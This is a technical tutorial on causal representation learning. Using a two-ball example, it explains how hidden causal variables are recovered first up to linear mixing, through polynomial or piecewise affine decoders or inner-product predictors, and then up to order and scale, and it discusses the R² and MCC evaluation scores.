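# Recovering hidden causal variables in two steps: first up to linear mixing, then up to order and scale

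## What it means to recover hidden causal variables

Causal representation learning is a field of machine learning that tries to recover hidden causal variables, such as the positions of objects, from raw data such as images. It combines two older fields. Causal inference studies how variables affect one another, and usually assumes they have already been measured. Representation learning trains neural networks to turn images, text or sound into short vectors of numbers, usually without considering whether any single number corresponds to anything in the world. Causal representation learning also computes a short vector from raw data, but aims for each entry to be one of the causal variables.

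A common strategy recovers the hidden variables in two steps. The first step learns a vector equal to the true variables multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix. The second uses further structure in the data to undo that matrix, leaving only the order and scale of the variables unknown.

### Two balls in a box

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses computer-drawn pictures of two balls. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers, but the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the two balls determine all of them. These four coordinates are the latent causal variables, written as a vector z of length d = 4. The program that draws the picture is the mixing function g, so the observation is x = g(z). A learner receives many pictures x and knows neither z nor g.

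The task makes sense only if different values of z give different pictures. If the balls looked exactly alike, swapping them would leave the picture unchanged, and no method could tell which coordinates belonged to which ball.

The variables are causal because the position of ball 1 influences where ball 2 ends up. A structural causal model writes down such influences as one equation per variable. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own; the noise terms are independent of one another, and the chain of causes never loops back on itself. The smallest useful case keeps only the horizontal positions:

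z₁ = u₁
z₂ = z₁ + u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Ball 1 lands at a random position, and ball 2 lands at ball 1's position plus a separate random error. The variance of z₂ is therefore 2, and the correlation between the two positions is 1/√2, about 0.71.

These equations also determine what happens when somebody intervenes, which a table of correlations does not. If an experimenter fixes ball 2 at position 3, the second equation becomes z₂ = 3. This is a do-intervention. If the experimenter instead places ball 2 at random, ignoring ball 1, the equation becomes z₂ = v, where v is a fresh random number. Both are hard interventions, because they cut ball 2 off from its cause. A soft intervention only changes how ball 2 depends on ball 1, say to z₂ = 0.5z₁ + u₂, or changes the spread of u₂. Many papers call hard interventions "perfect" and soft ones "imperfect".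 Changing ball 2 in any of these ways doesn't affect ball 1, but moving ball 1 would also move ball 2. An environment is a dataset gathered under one such fixed condition.

### Why reconstruction is not enough

An autoencoder is the obvious way to get a short vector from a picture x. An encoder f computes a representation ẑ = f(x), a decoder h turns ẑ back into a picture, and training adjusts both until h(f(x)) = x. If the reconstruction is perfect, ẑ has kept everything that z determines about the picture, but ẑ need not resemble z.

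Take any invertible map b on vectors of length d, apply it after the encoder, and undo it before the decoder. The new encoder is b∘f, the new decoder is h∘b⁻¹, and

h(b⁻¹(b(f(x)))) = h(f(x)) = x.

Ahuja and colleagues point out that the new pair reconstructs every picture exactly as well as the old one. The map b might replace the two positions with their sum and difference, or bend them into something with no simple description. More pictures or better training do not help, since both pairs already have zero error.

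Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. In one of their examples, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no estimation method can recover μ and σ separately, even from infinitely many tosses.

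Full identifiability often can't be achieved, so the usual goal is identifiability up to a class of transformations. Since x = g(z), the encoder f produces the representation ẑ = f(g(z)), which is a function of the true variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, say that an encoder identifies the variables up to a class when f∘g belongs to that class. For plain reconstruction, the class contains every invertible map, so identifying z up to this class reveals very little about it.

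### The impossibility result for unrestricted mixing

Assumptions about the hidden variables, such as statistical independence, can shrink the class. Most maps b would turn independent variables into dependent ones, so the learner could reject them. Recovering independent variables from a mixture is called independent component analysis (ICA), and assuming independence works well when the mixing is linear but fails when it is nonlinear. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the space of mixing functions is unrestricted.

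When the mixing can be nonlinear, finding independent components is not enough to recover the hidden variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why for two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, using a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. The first component is x₁ itself. The second is, for each data point, the fraction of points with the same x₁ that have a smaller x₂. This fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so knowing x₁ gives no information about it. The two components are therefore independent, and the data can be rebuilt from them, but they need not match the true variables. The construction works just as well starting from some arbitrary function of x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁, and each component can then be stretched to have any distribution. Assuming a particular distribution for the hidden variables therefore does not solve the problem.

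Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version that applies directly to modern neural networks. Let z have at least two entries, all independent, with any density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps that leave the distribution of z exactly as it was, while almost everywhere each output depends on every input. Such a map is not hard to build:

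1. Stretch each axis separately until each variable is a standard Gaussian.
2. Rotate, so that every new coordinate combines all the old ones. Independent standard Gaussians look the same after any rotation.
3. Undo the stretching of step 1.

The thoroughly mixed variables have the same distribution as the original latent variables z. A method that sees only the data x cannot distinguish a world with z from a world with the mixed variables, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. "Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" also reports an experiment that trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods meant to separate the factors of variation. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the study found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

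Their theorem covers only independent variables, though they expect it to extend beyond these. Causal variables are usually dependent, which creates another difficulty. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) explains that the noise terms offer an alternative explanation of the data. With the two balls, u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₂ − z₁ are independent, and the picture is a function of them as well as of z₁ and z₂. A learner constrained to return independent variables could therefore return the position of ball 1 and the gap between the balls, and lose the causal link. Finding independent components also doesn't show that the true variables were independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that Darmois's construction yields independent components from dependent sources too.

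Hidden causal variables can still be recovered, but only with restrictions on the model and matching structure in the data. The main task in the field is therefore to find restrictions that are strong enough to help but still believable.

### From an arbitrary map down to order and scale

Most results in the field leave one of a few classes of ambiguity. Each class in the table contains the one below it.

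| Class | Relation of ẑ to z | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary invertible map | ẑ = a(z) | a whole function |
| Affine equivalence | ẑ = Lz + c | d² + d numbers |
| Linear equivalence | ẑ = Lz | d² numbers |
| Permutation and rescaling | ẑ = DPz | an ordering and d nonzero numbers |

L is an invertible matrix that must be the same for all the data. P reorders the variables, and D multiplies each by a nonzero number, which can be negative. Subtracting the average from z and from ẑ removes the constant c, which makes an affine relation linear.

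*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of identifiability that fall outside this ordering. In component-wise identifiability, each learned coordinate is an invertible, possibly nonlinear function of a single true variable. In the weaker block-level form, groups of variables are separated from one another but stay mixed within each group. The meaning of "disentangled" also varies between papers. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), it requires a one-to-one match between learned and true coordinates up to order, scale and shift, so a representation that is only linearly equivalent to the truth does not qualify.

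The data cannot resolve the ambiguity in the last row of the table, the order and scale of the variables. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are in metres, and a learner returns ball 1's position in centimetres, z₁′ = 100z₁. Its decoder divides by 100 before drawing. Its causal equation is z₂ = 0.01z₁′ + u₂, and where the experimenter set z₁ = 3, it has z₁′ = 300. Every picture is the same, with or without interventions. Listing ball 2 before ball 1 also changes no pictures, provided the causal arrow moves with the labels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved this in general, for nonlinear as well as linear rescalings. They showed that for any intervention on the true variables, some intervention on the rescaled ones touches equally many variables and yields the same observations. To fix the order and scale, somebody has to look at what each coordinate controls, name it, and measure it in known units at least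 a few times.

Because the variables' scale remains unknown, one cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, though von Kügelgen and colleagues show that an information-based measure of how strongly one variable influences another is unaffected. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat learned variables as stand-in measurements and ask when a stand-in is good enough. To estimate the average effect of a treatment on an outcome, an analyst cannot use a version of either one with an unknown nonlinear distortion, but such a version can be enough for a common cause that the analyst only wants to adjust for.

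### The running example and the two steps

Suppose now that a first step has succeeded on the two balls and has produced a representation linearly equivalent to the truth, ẑ = Lz, where L has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1):

ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂
ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂

If the balls are at 1 and 3, the representation is (5, 4). Neither number is the position of a ball, and both change when either ball moves. No information is lost, because the inverse L⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so z₁ = ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ = 1 and z₂ = −ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂ = 3. The mixing is a problem when someone tries to intervene on one ball by changing a single coordinate. Raising ẑ₁ by one while holding ẑ₂ fixed moves ball 1 one unit to the right and ball 2 one unit to the left.

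The learner does not know L, because it never sees z. Before the first step, the unknown was an arbitrary invertible function, which no finite list of numbers describes. Afterwards, the unknown is only the d² entries of a matrix, which means four numbers here and sixteen for the full picture with two coordinates per ball. The second step looks for an unmixing matrix B such that Bẑ equals z up to permutation and rescaling, or in symbols BL = DP. The inverse of L is one such matrix, but there are many others. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (3, −3) is equally valid and returns z₂ followed by 3z₁.

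The covariances of ẑ are not enough to find B. In the example, ẑ₁ has a variance of 10, ẑ₂ has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 7. These values give three equations, which cannot determine the four entries of L even if the causal equations are known. Interventions, statistical independence and sparsity can each supply the missing information.

Ahuja and colleagues call their affine result a "stepping stone", and the term fits the first step of this strategy in general. The two steps need different assumptions. The first requires a restriction on the mixing function or the training task, and many versions allow any causal relations among the variables. In the second, the candidate transformations are matrices, so a condition such as "this coordinate stays constant in that environment" becomes a few linear equations.

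### Scoring each step

Two scores are standard, and both require the true variables, so in practice they are mostly computed on synthetic data. The R² score tests the first step. One fits a linear regression that predicts each true variable from all the learned coordinates, then averages the share of variance explained across the variables. In the example, R² is exactly 1 because z₁ = ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ and z₂ = −ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂ hold without error. It would also be 1 for any other invertible matrix, including one that only reorders and rescales, so R² cannot show whether the second step has happened. Lost information lowers R², and so does a nonlinear relationship between the true and learned variables. For a single standard Gaussian variable z, the representation ẑ = z³ is invertible, but a linear regression explains only 60 per cent of the variance.

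The mean correlation coefficient, MCC, tests the second step. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use for this purpose to work by Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka in 2016. One computes the absolute correlation between every true variable and every learned coordinate, pairs them off one to one so that the total is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs:

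MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

where π runs over the possible pairings. If there are more learned coordinates than true variables, the spare ones stay unpaired, as in the definition in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026). Reordering and rescaling do not affect the score, so a perfect second step gives 1.

On the example it helps to write the learned coordinates in terms of the noise: ẑ₁ = 3u₁ + u₂ and ẑ₂ = 2u₁ + u₂. The correlations are then

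| | ẑ₁ | ẑ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| z₂ | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The best pairing matches z₁ with ẑ₁ and z₂ with ẑ₂, which gives an MCC of 3/√10, about 0.95. This looks like success even though both coordinates of the representation blend both balls. Much of this score comes from the causal link. If z₁ and z₂ were independent with variance one, the same matrix L would give an MCC of about 0.80. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian variables with equal pairwise correlations, the MCC of a blended representation approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1.

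R² can mislead in a similar way when it is used to see what each coordinate contains. By a formula that Yao and colleagues derive, a coordinate equal to z₁ still has an R² of 0.5 for predicting z₂, because ball 2 follows ball 1. When variables are causally related, an MCC should therefore be compared with the representation's MCC before unmixing. In the example, the whole second step raises the MCC only from 0.95 to 1.

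## Reaching a linear mixture by reconstructing the data

Reconstruction alone is not enough because an unrestricted decoder can undo any invertible distortion of the hidden variables. One remedy is to restrict the decoder to a form that can undo only linear distortions. If the autoencoder still reconstructs every observation perfectly, its representation must equal the true variables up to an invertible matrix and a constant shift. This works only if the true mixing function has the same restricted form, since otherwise no permitted decoder could reproduce the data.

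Researchers have proved that reconstructing the data can recover the hidden variables up to a linear mixture when the decoder is polynomial. The proof for piecewise linear decoders, which include many neural networks, also requires an assumption about the distribution of the hidden variables.

### Polynomial mixing

Ahuja and colleagues assume that every observed number is a polynomial in the hidden variables. If the hidden variables are the horizontal positions of the two balls, z₁ and z₂, and the polynomial has degree two, each observed number is a weighted sum of 1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂ and z₂². The weights form a coefficient matrix G, with one row per observed number and one column per term. With d hidden variables and degree p, G has a column for every product of at most p variables, including the constant 1 and products that repeat a variable, such as z₁².

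Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The mixing function g is a polynomial of known degree p, and G has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.
- The range of z, over all environments together, has a non-empty interior. In other words, it contains a small ball of full dimension d.
- The learned decoder h is also a polynomial of degree p, and the range of the encoder's outputs has a non-empty interior too. The encoder can otherwise be any function.

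If the autoencoder reconstructs every observation exactly, then ẑ = Lz + c, with the same invertible matrix L and constant vector c for all the data. The theorem needs no interventions and allows any distribution over the range and any causal relations among the variables. Full column rank also guarantees that different values of z give different observations, because the list of terms includes z itself and a matrix of full column rank maps different lists to different outputs.

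In the two-ball example, a quadratic decoder can undo the linear mixture from the previous section but not the nonlinear one below. In the linear mixture, z₁ = ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ and z₂ = −ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂, so a decoder can compute the product z₁z₂ as −ẑ₁² + 3ẑ₁ẑ₂ − 2ẑ₂², which is still quadratic. The representation ẑ₁ = z₁, ẑ₂ = z₂ + z₁² is also invertible, but to obtain z₂² the decoder would have to compute (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁²)², which contains ẑ₁⁴. A quadratic decoder therefore cannot reconstruct the data from this representation.

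### The degree argument

The proof is easiest to follow with a single hidden variable, three observed numbers, and degree two for both g and h. Write H for the coefficient matrix of the learned decoder. Perfect reconstruction means that, for every z in the range,

H · (1, ẑ, ẑ²)ᵀ = G · (1, z, z²)ᵀ.

G is an invertible three-by-three matrix. H must also be invertible, because the values of the right-hand side do not all lie in one plane through the origin. Multiplying by the inverse of H shows that ẑ and ẑ² are both polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain a z⁴ term, which is impossible, so ẑ has degree one.

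For several variables, Ahuja and colleagues run the argument in the opposite direction and express z through ẑ:

1. Choose as many rows of G as it has columns, so that they form an invertible square matrix, and multiply both sides by its inverse. Every term in the list, including each zᵢ and each power zᵢᵖ, is now a polynomial in ẑ of degree at most p.
2. Suppose that some zᵢ has degree k in ẑ, with k at least two. Then zᵢᵖ has degree kp, which is more than p and contradicts step 1.
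3. Every zᵢ therefore has degree one in ẑ, so z is an affine function of ẑ. This function is invertible because two different values of z never share the same ẑ.

The contradiction in step 2 depends on the non-empty interior. Two different polynomials can agree at a few points, but not throughout an interval or a ball. Suppose a single variable z takes only the values −3, 0, 1 and 2. At these four points z⁴ = 7z² − 6z, so a quadratic decoder can recover z exactly from ẑ = z², as z = (7ẑ − ẑ²)/6. This makes ẑ a valid representation, although it is not an affine function of z.

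The interior is also empty if one variable is an exact function of the others. If ball 2 always landed exactly on ball 1, the pairs (z₁, z₂) would all lie on a line. In the running example, the random error u₂ spreads them over the plane. Data from a single do-intervention also lie in a flat slice, but the interior is still nonempty if the other environments fill out the range.

The learner does not need to know the degree p exactly. Ahuja and colleagues suggest starting from an upper bound and lowering it until perfect reconstruction becomes possible, while requiring H to have full column rank. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) adopts the same assumptions and shows that the data also determine the number of hidden variables, d, essentially because the observations fill out a d-dimensional surface.

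### Tests with polynomial decoders

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with 6 or 10 hidden variables, polynomials of degree 2 or 3, and 200 observed numbers per data point. They drew every entry of G from a standard Gaussian. The hidden variables were either independent and uniform between −5 and 5, or came from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise and a random graph. The graph averaged either half an arrow per variable (sparse) or one (dense). The encoder was a small neural network, and the decoder was a polynomial of the correct degree. Each run used 10,000 training points without interventions, and the scores are averages over five random seeds.

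G can have full column rank only if there are at least as many observed numbers as columns. The number of columns is the binomial coefficient C(d + p, p), which grows quickly with both d and p.

| d | p | Observed numbers needed | R², uniform | R², sparse causal | R², dense causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3 | 84 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2 | 66 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
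| 10 | 3 | 286 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The results for uniform variables are almost perfect. Those for causal models are worse, although the theorem applies equally to both in the first three rows. The shortfall in those rows must come from finite data and imperfect training, which the theorem doesn't account for. It also varied between runs; the lowest score, 0.72, has a standard error of 0.15.

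R² rose to at least 0.97 in every setting when Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training points in which a do-intervention fixed one variable at 2. They still measured R² on data without interventions. Interventions weaken the dependence between variables, so the data cover the range more evenly. But the extra points also doubled the size of the training set, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

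The reconstruction error was a poor guide to R², but it is all that a learner can check without the true variables. In the last row of the table, the mean squared error was 8.59 for uniform variables and only 1.55 for dense causal models. The observations are on different scales in the two cases, but a learner would have no obvious reason to distrust the result for dense causal models.

A further problem with the last row is that the theorem does not apply to it. With 10 variables and degree 3, full column rank requires at least 286 observed numbers, and the experiment had 200. Ahuja and colleagues also prove a version for sparse polynomials, in which many terms never occur. There, G needs columns only for the terms that do occur, which must include each variable on its own and a power of it with an exponent of at least (p + 1)/2. For 10 variables and degree 3, the terms zᵢ and zᵢ³ would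 be enough, so 20 observed numbers could suffice.

The high power must be present for every variable. Suppose the observation consists of z₁, z₂ and z₁², with no z₂² term. The distorted representation ẑ₁ = z₁, ẑ₂ = z₂ + z₁² then still permits exact reconstruction, because a quadratic decoder can compute z₂ as ẑ₂ − ẑ₁² and does not have to output z₂².

The sparse version does not cover the last row either, because every entry of G was a random Gaussian number, so all 286 terms were in use. The scores in that row therefore neither confirm the theorem nor count against it. The score of 0.99 for uniform variables does suggest that full column rank, though sufficient, is stricter than necessary. Even without it, 200 random cubic functions of ten variables may well determine those variables.

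### Piecewise affine mixing

Many neural networks compute piecewise affine functions. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries and applies a different affine map in each. Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers, have the same effect.

Limiting the decoder to piecewise affine functions is not enough to guarantee a linear mixture. Suppose that ẑ₁ equals z₁ when z₁ is negative and 2z₁ when it is positive. The decoder can halve the positive values before reconstructing the data and still be piecewise affine. Unlike a polynomial decoder of fixed degree, it can undo a nonlinear distortion, so another constraint is needed to rule the distortion out.

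For this purpose, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) assume in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that the hidden variables z follow a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted average of finitely many Gaussian distributions. Doubling the positive values of z₁ halves its density just above zero and leaves it unchanged just below zero. No Gaussian mixture has such a jump, so the distorted variables violate the assumption.

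The mixture may have any number of components, and the learner need not know how many. The variables can depend on one another, both overall and within each component. A single Gaussian also counts as a mixture, so the running example qualifies if u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian. The observations may also contain independent noise with a known distribution.

The proof compares two models that produce the same distribution of observations, one with mixing function g and mixture P, and the other with g′ and P′.

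1. Find a region of observations so small that both g and g′ are affine there and every observation comes from exactly one value of the hidden variables.
2. An affine map turns one Gaussian mixture into another. Inside the region, the density of x is therefore a piece of an affinely transformed P, and also a piece of an affinely transformed P′.
3. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, which means that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The two transformed mixtures must agree everywhere, and so P′ is an affine transformation of P.

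Step 1 requires g to be "weakly injective", meaning that at least one small region of observations must have a unique origin, and observations with infinitely many possible origins must have measure zero. Kivva and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise with the example g(z) = |z|. Two mixtures with equal weights and equal variances, one with means −2, −1 and 3 and the other with means −2, 1 and 3, give the same distribution of |z|, because changing the sign of the middle mean does not affect it. But no affine map turns one mixture into the other.

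Knowing the distribution of z is still not enough to tell which z produced each observation. Kivva and colleagues construct two piecewise affine functions that turn the same mixture into the same distribution of observations, although no affine map relates them. To exclude such cases, they assume that g is continuous and one-to-one everywhere. Any remaining ambiguity is then a continuous piecewise affine map that leaves the mixture unchanged. If this map had a kink, the affine pieces on its two sides would agree along the kink and could otherwise differ only by a reflection. A reflection would fold the space, so the map would no longer be one-to-one. The map therefore has no kinks and is affine, so ẑ = Lz + c for every observation.

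If the variables are also independent within each component, and the ratio of a variable's variances in two of the components is different for every variable, then the variables can be recovered up to order, scale and shift, rather than only up to linear mixing.

Kivva and colleagues checked the theory on 50 simulated models small enough to compute the likelihood exactly. In all 50, only the true parameters maximised it, even in some cases that broke the assumptions. On real data, they could only check whether different runs agreed. They trained a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that models the whole distribution of the data, ten times on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The MCC between runs was about 0.7 before linear alignment and 0.91 to 0.94 after it. This is consistent with the runs learning the same representation up to a linear map, but they could also agree on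 the wrong variables.

Kivva and colleagues name two practical limits. Their theorem applies to models that maximise the likelihood, but a variational autoencoder maximises only a lower bound on it, and the optimisation can get stuck. They also note that a popular architecture may not be a realistic model of the world. Gaussian mixtures and ReLU networks can together approximate any distribution of observations, so a model can fit well even if the true hidden variables did not follow a Gaussian mixture.

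### Comparing the assumptions

| | Polynomial mixing | Piecewise affine mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing function | Polynomial with full column rank | Piecewise affine, continuous and one-to-one |
| Distribution of z | Any, if its range has a non-empty interior | Gaussian mixture |
| Known in advance | The degree, or an upper bound on it | Neither the network architecture nor the number of components |
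| Observed numbers | At least C(d + p, p), or fewer for sparse polynomials | At least d |
| What the learner must match | Every observation | The distribution of observations |

The polynomial result is more attractive when the hidden variables are causally related in unknown ways, because it hardly restricts their distribution. But its assumption that the mixing function is a polynomial is harder to believe. In the pictures of the two balls, a pixel in a corner keeps its background colour over a wide range of ball positions and changes only when a ball reaches it. A polynomial that is constant over such a range is constant everywhere, so it cannot represent the change in colour when a ball arrives.

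A piecewise affine function can be flat, rise and flatten again, so it describes such a pixel better. But the balls must stay inside the box, and a Gaussian mixture gives some probability to positions arbitrarily far outside it. Even this simple example satisfies neither set of assumptions exactly, so it matters how badly the methods fail when their assumptions are only roughly true.

### When the decoder has the wrong form

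Kivva and colleagues show that neither of their assumptions can simply be dropped. If the mixing function can be arbitrary, any Gaussian mixture can produce the same observations as any other. If the distribution of z can be arbitrary, almost any two one-to-one piecewise affine functions can produce the same observations.

Ahuja and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem for mixing functions that are nearly polynomial. It assumes that a polynomial of degree p is close to g throughout the range, that the learned polynomial decoder reconstructs the data with a small error, and that the range contains a cube from −R to R in every direction. Under some technical conditions on the encoder and the coefficient matrices, ẑ is then close to a polynomial in z whose degree-k coefficients shrink roughly like 1/Rᵏ⁻¹ as R grows.

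This guarantee still allows considerable curvature in the outer parts of the cube. A quadratic term with coefficient 1/R contributes z²/R, which is small near the centre but as large as z at the edge. Enlarging the cube shrinks the coefficients, but it also makes g harder to approximate with a polynomial of fixed degree.

Ahuja and colleagues also repeated their experiments with an ordinary neural network as the decoder, but kept the true mixing function polynomial. The table gives the range of R² over the four combinations of d and p. It includes results for independent variables drawn from Gaussian mixtures, which they tested in the same way.

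| Hidden variables | Polynomial decoder | Polynomial, with interventions | Neural network decoder | Neural network, with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.83–0.95 | 0.83–0.94 |
| Sparse causal | 0.87–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.11–0.78 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Dense causal | 0.72–0.97 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.10–0.63 | 0.86–0.95 |

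For independent variables, the neural network decoder did only moderately worse than the polynomial one. No theorem explains this. The network could have compensated for a strongly nonlinear distortion of the variables, but training apparently tended not to find such a solution. For causally related variables without interventions, the first step often failed. Results also varied widely between runs where the averages were lowest. For sparse causal models with d = 10 and p = 3, the average R² over five seeds was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.43, so at least one run must have scored below zero, which is worse than always guessing the mean. With data from interventions, most of the loss in accuracy disappeared.

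The pictures of the two balls are a harder test, because the mixing function is not polynomial either. Ahuja and colleagues used a convolutional decoder, the usual choice for images, and trained the autoencoder without interventions. R² was 0.78 when the balls' four coordinates were independent, and 0.90 and 0.91 in two settings where ball 1 influenced ball 2. But the representation had 25 coordinates instead of four, because an autoencoder with four was difficult to train. A linear regression on 25 numbers can combine several curved functions of a position into a nearly linear one, so these scores are weaker evidence for an affine relation than the same scores would be with four coordinates.

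The gap between the theorem and the trained model can be even wider in applications. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) studies how altering the activity of one or two genes changes the activity of thousands of others in a cell. The model's encoder uses a network of known relations between genes, proteins and biological pathways. The polynomial theorem allows any encoder, so using this network does not affect the guarantee. Zhang, Li and Zheleva build on the theorem to argue that their model can identify the hidden causal graph.

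However, they train a leaky ReLU network as the decoder. On one dataset it maps 105 hidden variables to 5,000 genes, which is too few even for a quadratic polynomial with every term, since that would need 5,671 observed numbers for full column rank. On the two larger datasets, with 8,563 genes, the decoder passes 414 or 300 hidden variables through layers of 128 units. Any continuous function from that many variables to 128 numbers must send some different inputs to the same output, so the theorem for piecewise affine mixing does not cover this decoder either.

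The model can still predict well. For pairs of gene alterations that were absent from training, Zhang and colleagues report an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a similar model without the biological network. This R² measures how well predicted gene activity matches measured activity, not whether the hidden variables are correct. No one knows the true hidden variables in these cells, and Zhang and colleagues present the learned causal graph as a source of hypotheses to check against known biology.

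## Reaching a linear mixture by training a predictor

A learner does not have to assume a particular form of mixing function if each observation x comes with a target y to predict, such as a class label, the next word of a text or another patch of the same image. It trains a network to predict y from x and needs no decoder, because it never reconstructs x.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that two predictor networks have linearly equivalent representations if they make identical predictions and compute them through an inner product. The theorem relates the networks only to each other, so linking either one to the true causal variables requires a further assumption.

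### Predicting through an inner product

Many predictors compute the probability of each label as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·w(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·w(y′)).

The encoder f turns the observation x into a representation with M coordinates, and w gives each label y a vector of M weights. (Papers usually write g(y) for this vector, but here g is the mixing function.) The label's score is the inner product f(x)·w(y), and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all labels. Both f and w can be neural networks of any size.

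Suppose each picture of the two balls has one of three labels, 0, 1 or 2. One network has the representation (z₁, z₂) and the label weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its scores are 0, z₁ and z₂. With the balls at 1 and 3, the labels have probabilities of about 4, 11 and 84 per cent. A second network has the linearly mixed representation of the running example, ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂, and the label weights (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). For the same picture, ẑ is (5, 4) and the scores are again 0, 1 and 3. The two networks give the same label probabilities for every picture, and the matrix L with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns the first representation into the second.

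Roeder and colleagues' theorem rules out any other kind of relation between two networks that always make the same predictions. The proof has four steps, in which subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two networks.

1. Take two labels, a and b. The networks give both labels the same probabilities, so they also agree on the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x). The sum in the denominator is the same for both labels and cancels, which leaves

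   exp(f₁(x)·w₁(a)) / exp(f₁(x)·w₁(b)) = exp(f₂(x)·w₂(a)) / exp(f₂(x)·w₂(b)).

2. Take logarithms:

   (w₁(a) − w₁(b))·f₁(x) = (w₂(a) − w₂(b))·f₂(x).

3. Repeat this for M pairs of labels. Put the M difference vectors of the first network into the columns of a matrix V₁, and those of the second into V₂. The M equations become

   V₁ᵀ f₁(x) = V₂ᵀ f₂(x).

4. If both matrices are invertible, then f₂(x) = L f₁(x), with L = (V₂ᵀ)⁻¹V₁ᵀ.

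The matrix L depends only on the label weights, so it is the same for every observation. In the example, with label 0 as the reference, V₁ is the identity matrix and V₂ᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The inverse of V₂ᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which is the matrix L above.

If the scores also include a constant for each label, as they do in many classifiers, the relation is affine instead of linear.

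### The diversity condition

Step 4 needs M pairs of labels whose weight differences are linearly independent, which is called the diversity condition. With K labels, every difference w(a) − w(b) is a linear combination of the K − 1 differences from a single reference label, so at most K − 1 differences can be independent. A classifier therefore needs at least M + 1 classes. For example, a classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its representation has at most nine coordinates.

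Without enough labels, part of the representation is arbitrary. If we remove label 2 from the example, the only remaining log ratio is z₁. A network can then store z₁ in its first coordinate and z₂, z₂³ or nothing in its second, provided the label weights give the second coordinate no effect on the prediction.

Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild when there are enough labels, because the differences between randomly initialised weight vectors are almost never linearly dependent. Training could still make these differences nearly dependent, and the inverse in step 4 would then magnify any small discrepancy between the networks.

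Roeder and colleagues assume that both V₁ and V₂ are invertible. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) assumes invertibility for only one of the two networks, but also requires that network's representations to span all M dimensions. V₁ᵀf₁(x) then takes M linearly independent values. By step 3, V₂ᵀf₂(x) takes the same values, so V₂ must be invertible too.

### Models that have this form

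An ordinary classifier fits the form if f is the network up to its last hidden layer and w(y) holds the final layer's weights for class y. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or part of a word). The representation f(x) is the last hidden layer, and w(y) comes from a table with one row per token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of coordinates in its representation. BERT, which predicts tokens deleted from a text, also fits. Roeder and colleagues note that Word2Vec, a method for learning word vectors, does not fit because it applies a further nonlinear function to the scores.

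Contrastive learning has no fixed list of labels. In contrastive predictive coding, the network receives one part of an image and has to pick another patch of the same image from a set of candidates, most of which come from other images. The candidates take the place of the labels, and w is a second network that computes a vector from each patch. The candidates change from one example to the next, but steps 1 and 2 hold for any two candidates in the same set.

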